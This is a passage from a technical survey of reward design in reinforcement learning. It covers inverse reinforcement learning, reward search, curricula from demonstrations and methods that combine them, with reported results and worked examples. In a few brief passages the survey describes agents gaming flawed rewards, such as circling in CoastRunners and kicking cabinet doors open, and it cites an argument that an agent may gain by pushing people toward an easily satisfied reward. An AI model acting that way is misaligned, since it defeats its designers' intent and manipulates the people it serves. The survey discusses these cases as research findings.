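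The last row is more surprising, since researchers often pick a discount factor for convenience. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had supposed in 2022 that it would give one. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. Any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

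Potential-based shaping explains the result for discount factors. Suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.99 but the true value is 0.98. The program can't rule out an added reward term of 0.99Φ(s') − Φ(s). At the true discount factor, that term equals harmless shaping plus 0.01Φ(s'). If Φ is 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere, the agent gets an unintended bonus of 10 every time it arrives in that state.

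This is a worst case, and a program that favors small or sparse rewards would not ordinarily choose a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards can restore a guarantee. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, but such a limit helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the sign of the inferred reward. With β = 1, a person who values finishing the corridor at 0.01 makes the right move at the last position 50.25% of the time, and one who values it at −0.01 does so 49.75% of the time. Either figure differs from 50% by two standard errors only after about 160,000 observed choices. Such errors matter less for a skilled demonstrator, whose choices are far from 50/50.

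### Adding other evidence

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can learn from several imperfect demonstrators when each one's level of suboptimality is declared. Each declaration limits which rewards fit, and the program keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit, so new data can never enlarge the set. One of the paper's guarantees holds without a near-optimal demonstrator, provided the demonstrators cover enough of the environment. But someone has to supply the levels of suboptimality, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that they can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

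Looking at how a person decides might reveal a reward that their actions leave undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that loses only if Bob has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have judged the odds from her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he has the tens. These two rewards are exact opposites, but both explain her call. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell which reward she has by checking whether she relied on the cards or Bob's manner. With a human brain, the observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards.

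Asking people to compare two stretches of behaviour is more practical. In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, such comparisons can determine the reward of every possible transition if the data are unlimited and people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, so that the frequency of each answer shows how much better one stretch is than the other. Comparisons are behaviour too, so inferring reward from them still requires assuming that people mostly prefer what they say they prefer.

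### Treating a written reward as evidence

An agent can also consider several possible rewards and act cautiously where they differ. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply this idea to hand-written rewards. They assume that a designer tests a reward in a training environment and tends to choose one that produces good behaviour there. The written reward is then evidence about what the designer wants in similar environments, but little evidence about what they want elsewhere.

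Both rewards are weighted sums of features. Write w̃ for the weights the designer wrote, w for the weights they may have intended, and φ̃ for the average features of an agent that follows w̃ in M. The probability of writing w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ e^(β w · φ̃),

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · e^(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

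P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of the exponential over every reward the designer could have written, and computing it exactly requires solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w) either with a sample of rewards or by running maximum-entropy IRL as if the designer had given β demonstrations with features φ̃.

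In one example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so any weight on lava would produce the same behaviour there. If the robot later meets lava, the reward Alice wrote gives it no information about the right weight for lava.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or 10, and each step is worth −1. A four-step route crosses one square of lava, and an eight-step route avoids it. On average the short route is worth −4 and the long one −8, so a robot that maximises average reward takes the short route through the lava. In the worst case the short route is worth −14 and the long one is still worth −8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of a sample of plausible rewards.

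They tested this on simulated maps with about 5% lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the new map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could drive to the lava, while the cautious one went to the target, where both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no feature for lava. The cautious robot still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. When the reward relied on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

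A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. Maximising the average has another danger besides the lava. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent able to influence people may gain by pushing them to act on a reward that is easy to satisfy, even if that reward is very unlikely to be what they want.

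A designer can also provide more evidence from the start. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the program infers one true reward from all of them. The designer then doesn't have to find a single reward that works in every environment.

Inverse reward design helps only if the written reward works in the environment where the designer tested it. If the CoastRunners score had been tested on tracks where collecting targets and finishing went together, a cautious agent would have allowed for both aims when it reached the lagoon. But OpenAI's agent trained in the game that contained the lagoon, so inverse reward design would have treated its circling there as evidence of what the designer wanted.

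## How the approaches compare and combine

To help an agent learn better, a designer can change its reward, training tasks or starting policy. The approaches differ in which of these they change and what they need to change it.

| Approach | What it needs | What it changes | Eases sparse rewards? | Helps with specification? | Main cost | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward search | A measurable task objective and a set of possible rewards | Reward | Yes, if some candidates score higher than others | Partly: it rejects rewards that do badly on the objective but can't correct the objective | Dozens to thousands of training runs | Every candidate scores zero, or the winner suits only one learning algorithm |
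| Curriculum | Easier versions of the task, often in a simulator that can start anywhere | Tasks | Yes | No | Finding or setting up the easier tasks | The agent moves on too soon, forgets, or learns something that doesn't carry over |
| Bootstrapping from a policy | A controller, recorded episodes or a trained policy | Starting policy | Yes, if the policy gets close to success | Indirectly, by making some behaviour more likely | Obtaining the policy | Early loss of skill, or bad habits that remain |
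| Bootstrapped reward | The learner's own estimates or answers | Reward | Only if those estimates or answers are already useful | No | Little beyond ordinary training | The learner reinforces its own mistakes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, and an environment to practise in | Reward | Often, because the inferred reward can be dense | Yes, as far as the demonstrations reveal what people want | Collecting demonstrations and training repeatedly | The reward fits the demonstrations but fails elsewhere |

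### Adding reward search to the other approaches

AutoRL changes neither the tasks nor the starting policy, so a designer can combine it with a curriculum or a base policy, as Faust and colleagues point out.

In the corridor, the search over the weight of the finishing bonus usually can't rank the candidate weights because they all score the same. A curriculum would fix this by starting each agent next to the end and then moving its starting point further back. With a positive weight, the agent learns the whole walk in about 40 episodes, and with a negative weight it learns not to finish. The scores then differ, so the search can find a good weight.

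The search also repeats any added computation in every training run. Training 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, takes about ten times as long as a single run and needs about 100 times as many processors. A curriculum that made each run 50% longer would make the whole search 50% longer. Searching first and adding the curriculum later would be risky, because the best reward depends on how the agent learns.

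### Measuring good behaviour or showing it

Reward search and IRL both produce a reward, but reward search needs a way to score the resulting behavior, while IRL needs examples of good behavior. The AutoRL navigation search used almost 32 years of simulated driving and no examples of good driving. For IRL, Abbeel and Ng recorded a driver for two minutes in each style, then ran 30 rounds of reinforcement learning. The tasks are too different to say which method used fewer resources overall, but the search needed far more practice.

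Ma and colleagues object that expert demonstrations are expensive and sometimes unavailable, and that IRL produces rewards nobody can interpret. The second objection applies to rewards stored in a neural network, but not to Abbeel and Ng's, which were short lists of weights that anyone could read. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that many open-ended tasks have no formula for success. For those tasks, a reward search needs a person or a model to judge the results.

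If demonstrations are available, a designer could also just copy them. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy et al., 2024) uses a road network to explain what a reward adds. In a network of 1,000 junctions with three roads leaving each, a program that copies drivers has to learn which road to take at every junction for every destination, which can require 3 million numbers. A reward needs only 3,000, one for each road, and a route planner can use them to work out which roads to take.

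Controlled comparisons between the approaches are rare, and no study seems to have run reward search and IRL on the same task with the same budget. An equal budget is hard to define because reward search mainly uses simulator time, while IRL also uses the time of someone who can do the task. The best evidence comes from studies that add one approach to another or remove one from a combination.

### A searched reward with a curriculum

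Ma and colleagues combined Eureka with a curriculum to teach a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. They first used Eureka to search for a reward for turning the pen to random target orientations, and trained a policy on the best one. They then continued training that policy on the same reward, with the targets in a sequence that made the pen spin.

The policy trained with the curriculum spun the pen for many cycles in a row. The policy from the first stage couldn't complete one cycle, and neither could a policy trained on spinning from scratch with the same reward, so the searched reward was not enough without the curriculum. The comparison didn't include a run with the curriculum and a human-written reward, so it's unclear whether the searched reward was necessary.

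### Turning demonstrations into a curriculum

A recorded solution provides a sequence of starting states that the agent can reach but that random walks from the goal may fail to find. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert et al., 2019) tested this in BabyAI, a set of gridworld levels in which an agent follows written instructions, using 1,000 program-generated solutions per level. The agent started one step before the end of a solution, then two steps before, and so on.

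They compared this with ordinary training using the same algorithm, PPO. The table gives the millions of frames each method needed to reach 99% success, or 95% on the last two levels:

| Level | Average solution length | Ordinary training | With curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 6 steps | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Put one object next to another | 13 steps | 80.4 | 58.1 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 20 steps | Not solved | 1.5 |
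| The same, with the door blocked | 35 steps | Not solved | 2.6 |
| Go to an object, many rooms | 53 steps | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| Pick up an object, many rooms | 54 steps | 76.2 | Not solved |

The curriculum was faster than ordinary training on four of the 12 levels, including three that ordinary training could not solve. It was slower or failed on the other eight. The agent didn't need the help on easy levels. On the largest levels, some solutions took more than 200 steps, so the curriculum had too many stages. Combining several stages into one made little difference.

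Dai, Hofmann and Williams (2021), in *Automatic Curricula via Expert Demonstrations*, divided each demonstration into sections. A simulated arm started from random states in the last section and moved back a section when its average reward passed a threshold. After the first section of the demonstration, it trained from the task's normal starting positions. Some of the policies also began with behaviour cloning, so the experiment separates the effects of cloning and the curriculum. These are success rates in per cent for picking up a block and placing it, with demonstrations divided into five sections:

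| Method | 100 demonstrations | 20 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations themselves | 92 | 95 | 80 | 100 |
| Cloning only | 60 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Curriculum only | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 |
| Cloning, then curriculum | 96 | 99 | 100 | 95 |

PPO without the curriculum or cloning never exceeded 10% success during training. Nearly all of the gain in final success therefore came from the curriculum. Cloning first generally shortened training, but with only one demonstration it lengthened it.

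In a harder task, the arm had to stack two blocks. With 20 demonstrations, cloning combined with the curriculum reached 96–100% success after 120 to 143 million steps. The reverse curriculum of Florensa and colleagues, which received no demonstrations, was still at 0% after 400 million steps. A third method used a single demonstration and moved through its curriculum quickly, but its success fell to zero when the blocks started in random positions.

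The number of demonstrations also affected which solution the arm learned. With 100 demonstrations, it placed the bottom block first in all ten runs, as the demonstrations did. With 20, it stacked the blocks where they were and then carried both to the goal in all ten runs. Both solutions earned the reward. If the order had mattered, the policies trained with 20 demonstrations would have been wrong despite their high scores.

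### Handing over control or phasing out a reward

*Task Phasing* (Bajaj, Sharon and Stone, 2022) uses demonstrations in two other ways. In one, temporal phasing, the learner and a demonstrator share control of each episode. At each step the learner acts with probability β, which rises from 0 to 1 during training.

This works poorly if one mistake can ruin an episode. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor is always right, but the learner makes a wrong move on 20% of its steps because it is still exploring. The pair completes 12% of walks when the learner controls half the steps, but the learner completes only 1.2% when it controls all of them, so the reward becomes rarer as the handover proceeds.

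In reward phasing, the learner acts alone, but its reward starts out dense. The program infers a reward R_d from the demonstrations with AIRL and adds it to the sparse task reward R_f:

R = (1 − β)R_d + R_f

As β rises to 1, the weight on the inferred reward drops to zero. Bajaj and colleagues prove that if the learner finds the best policy at every stage, its expected return on the real task never falls as β rises. This is because a lower weight on the inferred reward makes it less worthwhile to give up real reward for it.

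The best policy can still change suddenly. Suppose the inferred reward favours route A by 2 and the task reward favours route B by 1. Route A is better until β reaches 0.5, after which route B is better. Learning route B at that point could be as hard as learning it from scratch. The researchers therefore used an algorithm with a bonus for randomness, which makes the change gradual.

Temporal phasing and reward phasing were tested on three tasks with sparse rewards, with three runs each. In a game where tanks capture each other's flags, only temporal phasing beat the demonstrator. Reward phasing stole the enemy's flag about five times per episode but didn't win overall. On the two robot-arm tasks, reward phasing did best and beat the demonstrator. Temporal phasing got stuck with the demonstrator still in control about half the time, since an arm that opens its gripper may drop the block for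 good.

On each task, at least one of the two phasing methods beat hindsight replay with demonstrations, the imitation method SAIL, and a method that rewards exploration. However, someone has to choose the right phasing method for each task. Temporal phasing also had an advantage in these tests because it used the program that produced the demonstrations, not a policy learned from recordings.

### Restarting the learner inside IRL

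IRL usually runs reinforcement learning in a loop, so it can face the sparse-reward problem in every round. To avoid this, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) starts the learner from states in the demonstrations. In each episode, the learner starts at a random point in the demonstrations, takes a random action and then follows its current policy until the episode ends. The results show which actions lead to good outcomes under the current inferred reward.

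With T steps per episode and |A| possible actions, standard IRL can need on the order of |A|^T interactions. The corridor would be such a case if the only reward IRL could infer was one for finishing. Starting from demonstrated states reduces the worst case in each round to a number proportional to

T³|A|² / ε²,

where ε is the permitted error. (A further factor grows slowly with the number of possible policies and rewards.) Lengthening the corridor from 20 to 40 steps squares the first number but multiplies the second by only eight.

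The disadvantage is that the learner practises from states the demonstrator visited, which may differ from the states its own mistakes lead to. In the worst case, its loss grows with T² instead of T. Swamy and colleagues therefore developed FILTER, which can mix starts from demonstrated states with normal starts.

Given 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER found good policies significantly faster than the same kind of IRL without restarts in four of five simulated environments. An even mix of demonstrated and ordinary starts worked better for walking robots, while demonstrated starts alone worked better in mazes, where exploration is harder. Both methods used the same demonstrations, so the difference is good evidence that the restarts helped.

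FILTER must be able to place the learner in any demonstrated state, which *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls impractical for robots that are hard to reset. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) instead put the demonstrator's recorded steps into the learner's memory, so that it could learn from good states it hadn't reached itself. It also used the demonstrator's next action to improve the learner's value estimates. With these changes, IRL matched the demonstrator significantly sooner on MuJoCo tasks. However, the learner may still have to try many bad paths before it learns that they have low value.

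### Making an inferred reward easier to reuse

An inferred reward can be correct and still be hard for a new agent to learn from, because demonstrations don't determine its shaping. Sapora and colleagues also found that new agents trained on the final reward from a standard IRL method did badly even in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. On the four-legged ant, their return was negative.

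The first change was to how IRL learns the reward. The program averages five discriminators, trains them on all the learner's past behaviour, and occasionally restarts the learner from scratch. The discriminators therefore have to give useful rewards for both clumsy and skilled behaviour. New agents trained on the resulting rewards did much better, but some still learned slowly.

The second step searches for a potential Φ to add to the inferred reward. The program trains agents with different potentials and favours those whose agents learn fastest, measured by the area under the learning curve. The inferred reward serves as the task objective that reward search normally needs. Because the added term is potential-based, it can't change which policies are best, so it can't correct an inferred reward that is wrong.

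With this combination, called EvIL, new agents matched or exceeded the demonstrator on two tasks, and on the ant they scored thousands of points more than they did with standard IRL. The researchers then made ten variations of each of three robots by changing their limb lengths and joint ranges. EvIL consistently beat cloning and the same IRL method without the added potential across these variations.

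The search used 64 candidates in each of 300 generations, or 19,200 partial training runs. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that the search would use more resources than it saved if the runs took place on a real robot. It makes sense when simulation takes far fewer resources than practice in the final environment.

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, make a reusable reward by dividing the task into stages. To open a cabinet, a robot has to grasp the handle, pull the door far enough and leave it still. The designer writes a yes-or-no test for each stage, and the program trains a classifier to separate episodes that got past that stage from episodes that did not. The reward is

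R = k + ⅓ tanh(D_k),

where k is the current stage and D_k is that stage's classifier score. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, rewards in stage 1 lie between 0.67 and 1.33, and rewards in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33. A later stage therefore always has a higher reward. GAIL's classifier stops being useful once the learner matches the demonstrator, but DrS keeps its old failures, so its classifiers still have a difference to detect.

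DrS can use demonstrations as examples of success but doesn't require them. In the corridor, with stage tests at positions 5, 10 and 15, the agent would face four waits of about 32 episodes each instead of one wait of a million, if it mastered each stretch before moving on.

Mu and colleagues used 74 objects to learn a reward for picking and placing, then used that reward to train a new agent on 1,600 other objects. They did the same with faucets and cabinets. In all three tasks the learned reward beat a reward that gave only the stage number, and in two it did about as well as the human-written reward. When they treated picking and placing as a single stage, the learned reward failed to train new agents. Writing tests to identify the stages also takes much less work than writing a full reward. The human-written reward for opening a cabinet had over 100 lines of code, while their method,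 DrS, needed two yes-or-no functions.

The stage tests don't guarantee the intended behaviour. The researchers left out single-door cabinets because agents readily learned from the sparse reward to open them by kicking the side of the door.

### Improving the reward and the policy together

Eureka trains a new agent for every candidate reward, so each reward has to work from the agent's first random movements to its finished skill. ROSKA, the method of Huang and colleagues, removes this requirement by passing the best policy from one round to the next. It sets the new agent's parameters to

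θ = αθ_best + (1 − α)θ_random.

The agent starts from scratch at α = 0 and keeps everything the old policy learned at α = 1, though it may then adapt slowly to a different reward. For each reward, the program tries 12 values of α in short training runs and continues with the most promising one.

Huang and colleagues compared ROSKA with Eureka on six simulated robot tasks. ROSKA used 89% as much training data and did better on all six. On three of the tasks, they also tested fixed values of α:

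| Starting policy | Ant | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch (Eureka) | 10.3 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Half of the old policy | 11.0 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| All of the old policy | 11.1 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| Best blend found (ROSKA) | 12.1 | 9.1 | 24.3 |

This is one of the clearest controlled comparisons of a combination, because it counts the data used and varies the starting policy separately. Keeping the whole old policy helped a lot with the hand but lowered the humanoid's average, so how much of the old policy to keep matters. The scores measure ROSKA's policies, which carry over learning from several rounds, so the final reward might not train a new agent well from scratch. A designer who wants to reuse the reward would have to test that.

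RHyVE (Wu et al., 2026) also chooses rewards for a partly trained policy, and it switches from a dense reward to one closer to the task during training. The switch helped far more with one set of rewards written by a language model than with another, so the evidence for changing rewards during training is less consistent than the evidence for keeping the policy.

### Choosing an approach for three tasks

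Suppose a simulated arm has to push a plug into a socket, and the simulator detects when the plug is in. Ordinary training is worth trying first, since the BabyAI curriculum slowed learning on easy levels. If the arm fails 300 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1%, because at 1% this would happen only about 5% of the time. The next step is to start episodes with the plug almost in and gradually move the starting position back. This trains only one agent, so it takes far less compute than a reward search.

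If the curriculum stalls, the designer can add a search over reward code. Scoring each agent by how far it inserts the plug allows even failed attempts to be ranked. Someone should also watch the best agents, because the success test might accept a plug rammed in hard enough to damage the socket.

Suppose a real arm fits lids using a controller that gets each of 20 steps right 97% of the time, so it succeeds in 54% of attempts. A single Eureka search of 80 candidates, at 45 minutes each, would take 60 hours on the robot. The controller already succeeds often enough for the arm to learn from a sparse reward instead.

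How the arm should use the controller depends on whether the arm can recover from mistakes. If it can't, and a new policy that is right 80% of the time takes over on half the steps at random, the success rate falls to about 9%. If the new policy takes over only for the last step, the controller gets the arm to that step in 56% of episodes, so a jump-start is better than random sharing. Learning a small correction to the controller is another good option, especially with a person ready to take over, as in Res-HIL.

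Finally, suppose a company wants a car to drive in a way that passengers find comfortable. Its drivers can do this, but nobody can write a formula for it. Behaviour cloning is the easiest method to try first. If small errors build up and lead the car into situations missing from the drivers' recordings, IRL in a simulator is a better choice, with some episodes starting from recorded states.

The recordings should include situations where drivers have to trade one aim against another, such as braking gently against keeping a safe distance, because otherwise many different rewards will fit the recordings. If the company later changes to a heavier car, it can train a new policy on the inferred reward, and an EvIL-style search may be worthwhile if practice on the road is expensive. Passengers who can't score a ride may still be able to say which of two rides they preferred. The company can use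 these preferences to check the inferred reward and, if it collects enough of them, as the objective for a reward search.
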